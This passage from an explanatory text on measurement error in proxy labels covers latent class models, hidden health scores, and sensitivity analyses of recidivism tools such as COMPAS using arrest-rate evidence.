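| Corrected for the decision only | 51.4 | 68.2 | 75.1 | 61.9 |
| Corrected for both, true error rates | 73.7 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| Corrected for both, estimated error rates | 69.1 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 64.6 |
| Trained on the true outcome without treatment | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.9 |

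Another model was trained on error-free outcomes but did not account for the decision. It was only about 61% accurate, so perfect measurement would not have been enough here. Correcting for both problems worked well with the true error rates. With estimated rates, accuracy fell by up to ten percentage points, even though the researchers had built the simulation so that both anchors were exactly right. In two of the five settings they tried, both among the four above, analysts would have done better to leave the measurement error uncorrected.

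The researchers also used data from two real experiments, a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon and a job-training programme. They changed recorded outcomes at known rates, then checked how closely each model's predictions reproduced the average effect of the insurance or the training. With the true error rates, the method did about as well as a model trained on the unaltered outcomes. With estimated rates, it did well using the minimum and base-rate anchors but badly using any pair that included the maximum. In the Oregon data, the people at greatest risk of a new chronic condition had an estimated risk of only 81% to 85%.

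The researchers could diagnose this failure because they had the unaltered outcomes, which an agency would not have. They also changed outcomes at the same rate for everyone in a group, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when error rates differ within a group.

### Several indicators of one hidden condition

If nobody knows the error rates or has a believable anchor, several proxies for the same target may supply the missing information. Walter and Irwig warn that treating the best proxy, such as a senior clinician's diagnosis, as correct would bias the estimated error rates of the others.

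Latent class analysis assumes that each case belongs to one of two hidden classes, such as fraudulent and honest, and that every indicator can be wrong, with its own error rates a and b. Analysts then estimate the error rates and the share of fraud that best reproduce how often each combination of indicator results occurs.

Two noisy indicators are not enough to estimate how common the target is. Suppose an agency has an investigator's finding and an automatic data-matching alert for each of 1,000 claims. Both are positive for 180 claims, only the finding for 120, only the alert for another 120, and neither for 580. These counts are equally consistent with very different fraud rates. Half the claims could be fraudulent, with each indicator missing 40% of frauds and never marking an honest claim. Or 15.5% could be fraudulent, with each indicator catching every fraud but wrongly marking 17.1%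 of honest claims.

The five unknowns are the share of fraud and two error rates for each indicator. The data provide only three independent proportions, because the four proportions must sum to 100%.

One remedy is to apply the same two indicators to a second population. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that this can identify the error rates of both tests and the share of people with the disease in each population. Suppose that at another benefits office each indicator is positive for 12% of claims, and both are positive for 7.2%. The explanation with 15.5% fraud now fails, because indicators that wrongly mark 17.1% of honest claims would be positive for at least 17.1% of all claims, not 12%. The other explanation works if 20% of the second office's claims are fraudulent. The only other solution is the same one with the labels "fraudulent" and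 "honest" swapped.

Another solution is to add a third indicator, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. In general, k yes-or-no indicators in one population give 2ᵏ − 1 independent proportions from which to estimate 2k + 1 unknowns.

| Design | Observed proportions | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two indicators, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two indicators, two populations | 6 | 6 |
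| Three indicators, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four indicators, one population | 15 | 9 |

Even with enough proportions, the Hui-Walter design depends on three assumptions, listed in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*. The condition must be more common in one population than in the other, or the second population adds no new information. Each test must also have the same error rates in both populations. If investigators at one benefits office were stricter, the agency would have to estimate separate error rates for each office, and there would again be too many unknowns. The third assumption, conditional independence, also applies to the basic three-indicator design.

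### Indicators that share a cause of error

Two tests are conditionally independent if, for someone who already knows the true condition, the result of one test gives no further information about the result of the other. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains it in much the same way. If the error rates are a₁ and b₁ for one indicator and a₂ and b₂ for the other, the chance that both are positive is:

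(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)p + a₁a₂(1 − p)

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the indicators' errors are independent. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and three investigators each catch 180 frauds and never accuse an honest claimant. If they miss frauds independently, all three will catch about 65 of the frauds and all three will miss about 19, and the analysis can recover the true fraud rate and the investigators' error rates. But if all three miss the same 120 frauds because those are especially well concealed, they will agree about all 1,000 claims. An analyst who assumed independence would then conclude that 18% of claims were fraudulent and that the investigators never made a mistake, when in fact 30% are fraudulent and each investigator misses 40% of the frauds.

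Medical tests have the same problem. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that tests often measure the same substance in the blood, or all work less well in patients with milder disease, and that ignoring this can bias the estimates.

Analysts can allow particular indicators to share errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* analyzes four tests for an infection of sheep and goats. Its model allows shared errors between two blood tests that measure the same biological process, and between the other two tests, which some earlier studies had treated as independent.

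Each pair of tests that shares errors adds two unknowns, one for infected animals and one for uninfected ones. Four tests leave six proportions to spare, but they form six pairs, so letting every pair share errors would add 12 unknowns, raising the total from nine to 21. Analysts therefore have to decide which pairs to treat as independent, preferably based on how the tests work. A benefits agency, for example, would have to check whether its investigators see the data-matching alert before they reach a finding.

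### What a fourth indicator can test

With four indicators and nine unknowns, the data can contradict the model. The covariance of two indicators is the share of cases in which both are positive, minus the share we would expect if they were unrelated. Under the latent class model with conditional independence, it equals:

c₁₂ = p(1 − p)(1 − a₁ − b₁)(1 − a₂ − b₂)

The same formula holds for every pair, so whatever the error rates are:

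c₁₂ × c₃₄ = c₁₃ × c₂₄ = c₁₄ × c₂₃

Suppose indicators 1 and 2 come from investigators, while 3 and 4 come from payment records. If the covariance is 0.09 within each of these pairs and 0.03 between any investigator indicator and any payment indicator, the product of the two within-pair covariances is 0.0081, and the other two products are each 0.0009. In a large sample, that difference is too big to be due to chance. Either the indicators share errors or they reflect more than one hidden condition.

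Held-out data can test a measurement model in this exceptional case. Analysts can fit the model to some cases and check whether it predicts the combinations of results in the rest. If it doesn't, that is evidence against the measurement assumptions.

Passing the test still doesn't show that the hidden class is the one the agency cares about. Suppose 30% of claims have missing paperwork. Each of four indicators is positive for 80% of these claims and 10% of the others, whether or not the claim is fraudulent, and the indicators are independent within each group. The model will fit perfectly, with a hidden class containing 30% of the claims and with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 for every indicator. An analyst could easily call this class "fraud", but it consists of claims with missing paperwork. The data would be the same whether none or all of those claims were fraudulent. Adding more indicators of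 the same kind would only make the estimated share of claims with missing paperwork more precise.

### Hidden scores and fairness

Health varies by degree, so a hidden score suits it better than two hidden classes. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, estimated such a score from the public version of the health-cost data. They used eight indicators of a patient's underlying health: chronic conditions, blood pressure, blood sugar, anaemia, kidney function, cholesterol, total costs and avoidable costs. Their model used the previous year's records to predict underlying health, which it then used to predict the eight indicators. When calculating scores, they entered the same race for every patient, so two patients who differed only in race would get the same score.

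Among patients with the same cost-based score, White patients had on average 0.96 fewer chronic conditions than Black patients. Adjusting the cost score for race reduced the gap to 0.58. With the hidden health score, the gap was 0.05, and its confidence interval included zero.

Some of this improvement was again to be expected, because chronic conditions were one of the eight signs. An outcome left out of the model would have been a harder test.

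Boeschoten and colleagues also estimated how much each sign differs between White and Black patients with the same hidden health. Total costs were 21.9% higher for White patients. This figure assumes that the other seven signs reflect health equally well in both groups. They then repeated the procedure for each of the other signs and found a statistically significant difference every time, which casts doubt on the assumption behind each estimate. They couldn't drop the assumption altogether, because comparing the two groups gives only eight average differences and there would be nine unknowns: one bias for each sign and the real difference in health. If every sign understated Black patients' illness to a similar degree, the bias would appear in the model as better health among Black patients.

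Kraus and Kern's *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness* examines whether each racial group should have its own measurement model. Separate models put the groups on separate scales, which removes any difference between their averages. That helps if the difference comes from biased records, but it hides a real difference in health. In their simulations, a shared scale gave better-calibrated scores, and separate scales increased the errors most for the smaller group. But the simulated data included a real difference between the groups, so a method that removed it was likely to do worse.

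On the real health data, the researchers used a shared scale for health and left costs out of its indicators. Black and White patients with the same score then had similar cholesterol, kidney function and numbers of chronic conditions, but still differed in blood sugar, blood pressure and anaemia. They also measured past costs on both a shared scale and separate scales. The two versions fitted the data almost equally well, scoring 0.83 and 0.82 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, and the resulting health predictions had the same average error. These results illustrate why Kraus and Kern advise against choosing between such models by fit alone.

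Hidden-score models also assume that the hidden quantity causes its indicators. Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, contrast this with cases in which the indicators make up the quantity, as a household's possessions make up its wealth. Possessions count toward wealth even if they are uncorrelated. Millimet and Paloyo argue that economists often combine indicators by a standard recipe without deciding which case applies, and that the choice can change a study's conclusions. Their proofs concern indices used to explain an outcome, so they apply more directly to a model's features than to its label.

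Health seems to combine the two. High blood sugar is a sign of diabetes, but diabetes and kidney failure are parts of being ill. A model based on what all the indicators have in common gives little weight to an illness that rarely occurs with the others, so a patient whose only serious problem is kidney failure could get a low score for need.

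## Sensitivity analysis: how much proxy error a conclusion can survive

Analysts who can't estimate how often a proxy is wrong can still use sensitivity analysis, which means trying out different amounts of error to find the point at which a conclusion fails. Guerdan and colleagues note that the method comes from causal inference, where researchers use it to find how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to explain away a treatment's apparent effect.

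Suppose a court tests a tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend, with re-arrest as the proxy for reoffending. It has data on 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the results for both groups are the same:

| | Re-arrested | Not re-arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 280 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 450 |

The tool fails to flag 120 of the 400 reoffenders, a false negative rate of 30%. It flags 150 of the 600 other people, a false positive rate of 25%. By these measures, the tool is equally accurate for both groups.

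Now suppose the police caught every reoffender in group A but missed 50 in group B. Those 50 people are in the wrong column of group B's table. Let h be the number of hidden reoffenders, of whom the tool flagged h₁ and did not flag h₀. Then for group B:

true false positive rate = (150 − h₁) / (600 − h)

true false negative rate = (120 + h₀) / (400 + h)

| Hidden reoffenders whom the tool flagged | False positive rate, group B | False negative rate, group B |
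|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| 35 of 50 | 20.9% | 30.0% |
| None | 27.3% | 37.8% |

Group B's false positive rate stays at 25% only if the tool flagged 25% of the hidden reoffenders, but the group's false negative rate stays at 30% only if the tool flagged 70% of them. Both can't be true, so at least one of the two error rates must differ between the groups.

The court might accept a gap of up to five percentage points. If group B has 30 or fewer hidden reoffenders, neither gap can exceed that limit. With 31 or more, one of them could exceed it, and with more than about 110, one of them must. The claim of roughly equal accuracy is therefore secure only if the police missed no more than about 7% of group B's reoffenders, and the court's data don't show whether that is true.

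### How arrests differ from offending

Many offences never lead to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey which estimated that only about two in five violent victimisations in the US in 2019 were reported to the police. The paper also cites research on a small group of people who commit more than 100 crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each one.

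Enforcement is also uneven. A bulletin from the Presley Center (2026) at the University of California, Riverside, reports that US drug arrests rose from about 581,000 in 1980 to more than 1.58 million by 2000, as the War on Drugs expanded. Black and White Americans have consistently reported similar rates of drug use, but police have arrested Black Americans for drug offences at disproportionately high rates. A model trained on those arrests could learn who the police targeted as well as who broke the law.

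*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses convictions instead of arrests to avoid labelling people as reoffenders when they were arrested for crimes they didn't commit, accepting that more real crimes will go unrecorded. This choice lowers the proxy error rate a but raises b.

These problems affect a model's features as well as its label, because past arrests are usually among the inputs. The same arrest record can reflect different amounts of crime, as in the earlier example of two neighbourhoods. Yet *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that many re-arrest tools pass as racially objective because they give the same score to two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record.

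*Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024) reviews the research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. It concludes that most tests for algorithmic bias in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, and finds little research that tried to measure how much bias using arrest records creates.

### How much error overturns the COMPAS findings

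*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applied sensitivity analysis to COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for White ones. Its defenders replied that COMPAS was calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score had about the same chance of re-arrest.

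Researchers then proved that an imperfect tool can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups if the groups have different re-arrest rates. Some concluded that the gaps ProPublica found were just a by-product of the difference in re-arrest rates.

To test this, Fogliato and colleagues made two simplifying assumptions, which they call implausible in practice. The first was that everyone who was re-arrested had reoffended. The second was that the records captured all reoffending by Black defendants. All the error then consists of hidden reoffenders among White defendants, and α is their share of all White defendants. (It can also stand for the extra hidden reoffending among White defendants compared with Black defendants. An appendix extends the method to cases where the second assumption fails.)

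If α is 0.12, White and Black defendants reoffend at the same rate. Even then, the gaps in error rates grew for most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores. The gaps should have disappeared if different rates of reoffending caused them.

The reason is the same as in the two-group example. White defendants had a recorded false positive rate of 23% and a recorded false negative rate of 48%. Hidden reoffenders narrow the gap in false positive rates only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of them high-risk, and the gap in false negative rates only if it rated more than 52% high-risk. Both conditions cannot hold, so at least one gap must widen, whatever the value of α. This is the paper's most robust result, but it still depends on the two assumptions about whose offences are missing.

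The finding that COMPAS was calibrated is much more fragile. One standard test checks whether race helps to predict the outcome once the score is known. COMPAS passed this test on the recorded data. With α at 0.04, it could fail, depending on which defendants were the hidden reoffenders. With α at about 0.07, it failed whichever defendants they were.

A second test compares the two groups at each of the ten score levels. Twenty hidden reoffenders were enough to make COMPAS fail this test if they all had a score of 8. When the researchers limited the hidden reoffenders at each level to a tenth of the number recorded there, it took 30, spread over levels 6 to 8.

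These numbers come from a search for the most damaging arrangement of hidden reoffenders. The researchers acknowledge that real ones would probably be scattered across the scores. Failing a significance test also shows only that a difference is detectable, not that it is large. With more defendants in the data, a smaller proportion of hidden reoffenders could make the tool fail the test.

The same method gives a range for the AUC, which was about 0.69 for both groups in the recorded data. With α at 0.05, the true figure for White defendants could be from 0.63 to 0.76. With α at 0.12, it could be from 0.51 to 0.84, and an AUC of 0.51 is barely better than guessing.

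Label error can also make a fair tool look biased. The researchers built a second tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders, who were re-arrested less often than Black offenders with the same scores. The data recorded re-arrests for 13,552 White offenders. The tool could be calibrated if another 1,001 had reoffended without being re-arrested, which would be 6.9% of all White reoffenders. If that many existed, lowering White offenders' scores to match the arrest records would bias the tool in their favour.

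### Race and arrests for violent crime

Some researchers avoid the problem of uneven enforcement by predicting only arrests for violent crimes, where police have less discretion. They point out that the racial make-up of people arrested for these crimes roughly matches what victims report in surveys. Fogliato and colleagues examined this idea in 2021, using about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both listed as Black or White.

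| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Recorded arrest rates were higher for White offenders than for Black offenders in every offense category. The gaps for murder and rape were small and not statistically significant in the researchers' regression analysis.

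Much of the gap in arrest rates for assault came from differences between places. In Memphis, the police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar. Combining the areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points, because a much larger share of the Black offenders were in Memphis.

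Smaller gaps remained within many police agencies. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into investigating assaults on Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Different ways of recording crimes could also contribute. The data can't show how much each explanation matters.

The researchers also found no single effect of race. In incidents with White victims, arrest was generally more likely if the offender was White. In incidents with Black victims, this relationship was weaker, and for rape and simple assault it was reversed. The regression results also changed with the offender's age and the racial mix of offenders in the area. An analyst who used a single estimate from this study to correct every defendant's label would therefore make some labels worse.

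The study covers only crimes that the police knew about, and it can't identify wrongful arrests. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as White. Despite these limits, the study is strong evidence against treating violent arrests as a random sample of violent crimes, because the differences between places and offences are so large.

Those differences can distort a risk score even among people of the same race. Suppose one person has a 20% chance of committing a rape and another has a 20% chance of committing an aggravated assault. Averaged across the states, the arrest rate was 29% for rape and 63% for aggravated assault. The first person's chance of arrest would be 5.8% and the second's 12.6%, so a tool that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the second person as more than twice as risky.

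The 2021 results also affect how to read the COMPAS analysis, which assumed that the hidden reoffenders were White. This assumption is more plausible for drug crimes than for assault or robbery, where the police data suggest that Black offenders are more likely to avoid arrest. An analyst who doesn't know the mix of offences should therefore repeat the analysis, assuming that the hidden reoffenders belong to each group in turn.

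### Varying several biases together

Courts also have no outcomes for the people they detain, which is known as the selective labels problem. A proxy may therefore be wrong for some people and missing for others. Suppose the court in the first example had detained another 50 people from group B, and their scores were missing too. The 50 hidden reoffenders alone put the group's false negative rate between 26.7% and 37.8%. Including the 50 detained people widens that range to between 24% and 44%.

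Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, built a tool that does such calculations for biases from proxy error, missing cases, and an organisation's other policies that affect the outcome, all at once. For example, a bank might charge one group unfairly high interest rates, making that group more likely to default. A test of the bank's lending model would then count those defaults as evidence that the group was risky.

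An analyst draws a causal diagram of the biases, sets a limit on the size of each, and adds any other assumptions. The software then searches for the lowest and highest values of a fairness measure compatible with the recorded data. It needs only each person's group, label and prediction, so an outside auditor can use it without seeing the model's features.

In one test on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, Fawkes and colleagues examined a model trained to have equal error rates across groups. When they allowed up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing, the upper limit on the difference in error rates reached the largest value possible. Without further assumptions, the recorded data therefore could not support a claim that the model was fair, although this result doesn't show that it was unfair.

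Across 14 datasets, fairness measures that depend on the outcome were more sensitive to these biases. Demographic parity was the most robust. It compares only how often people in each group get a particular prediction, so wrong labels can't change it. This robustness is not a reason to prefer demographic parity if the question is whether the predictions are right.

Fawkes and colleagues also reproduced the 2020 limits for COMPAS under different assumptions. In one version, a reoffender's chance of appearing in the records no longer depended on features such as age or past offences, and the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value. The same thing happens in the first example if the tool flags hidden reoffenders as often as recorded ones. It would flag 35 of the 50 hidden reoffenders, and the false negative rate would stay at 30%.

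The range is narrower only because of the added assumption, so it is not better evidence. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others later, so analysts can see which ones produce the result.

### Testing a method with planted errors

Sensitivity analysis can show that label error matters, but not whether a method for correcting it works. Researchers usually test correction methods on synthetic data, where they know the true outcome because they generated it. They add errors to the labels, apply the method, and compare its results with the true outcome. For example, *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) reuses Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' simulation of arrests, in which the true amount of offending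 is known.

Guerdan and colleagues warn that such tests can make people overconfident if the planted errors don't resemble the real ones. They add that researchers often design a simulation to highlight the problem their method addresses.

Suppose the true reoffending rate is 50% in each of two groups. To test a correction method, a researcher hides 20% of the reoffenders in each group, leaving a recorded rate of 40%. The method divides the recorded rate by 0.8 and recovers the true rate for both groups. But if the police miss 10% of reoffenders in one group and 30% in the other, the recorded rates are 45% and 35%. The same correction turns these into 56.25% and 43.75%, so a method that passed its test perfectly would produce a gap of 12.5 points between groups with the same true rate.

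A failed test can be more informative than a successful one, because we have little reason to trust a method on real data if it does badly even when the planted errors match its assumptions. A method that does well still needs to be tested with errors that break its assumptions. For example, a researcher could simulate two cities with the same amount of crime, but give one Memphis's arrest rate and the other Nashville's. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues similarly simulated offences under a range of assumptions.

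### Deciding how much error is realistic

Liu and colleagues count it as evidence of validity if an evaluation's conclusion holds under different plausible assumptions about the proxy. The word "plausible" matters because an analyst can make a result look robust by testing only small errors. An analyst who stopped at α = 0.02 would probably have reported that COMPAS's calibration passed the regression test, while one who continued to 0.07 would have reported that it failed.

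Published arrest rates can't be used directly in such an analysis because the 2021 study measured the chance of arrest for one offence, while a re-arrest label covers all of a person's offences over a longer period. Suppose somebody commits three simple assaults, and the police learn of two in five such offences and make arrests for those at the study's rates. If each offence's chance of leading to arrest is independent of the others, a White offender would avoid arrest for all three about 46% of the time and a Black offender about 57% of the time.

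These rough figures suggest that hidden reoffending is common enough to matter. They also show that judging fairness requires knowing how much reoffending is hidden in each group, not just the total. The Pennsylvania tool would be calibrated if an extra 6.9% of White reoffenders were hidden, but in this example the extra hidden reoffenders are Black.

Estimating the error from the arrest data alone is not much help either. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues estimated the share of White reoffenders missing from the COMPAS data under two assumptions. If the riskiest defendants were certain to reoffend, the share was 12% to 18%, depending on the model. If a defendant's features determined exactly who would reoffend, it was about 55%. They consider both assumptions unlikely.

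Outside evidence is more promising. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a way to estimate how much offending goes unobserved and use that estimate to measure bias in risk tools. Victim surveys and studies in which people report their own offences can also narrow the range, although many of the self-report studies cover only young people in a few places.

The direction of the error is disputed. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that racial bias in arrests probably explains the bias it finds in the COMPAS data, but acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive. The figures for assault and robbery are a reason for caution, though they come from other states and don't cover drug crimes.

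If a claim fails at a level of error that nobody can rule out, the data don't support it, though it may still be true. A claim is much better supported if it holds even under errors far larger than the outside evidence suggests. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* points out that the bias in arrest data depends heavily on the type of crime and the place, so that evidence usually has to be local. For example, a court in Memphis could not rely on an estimate from Nashville, because Nashville police made arrests in about twice as large a share of simple assaults as Memphis police did.
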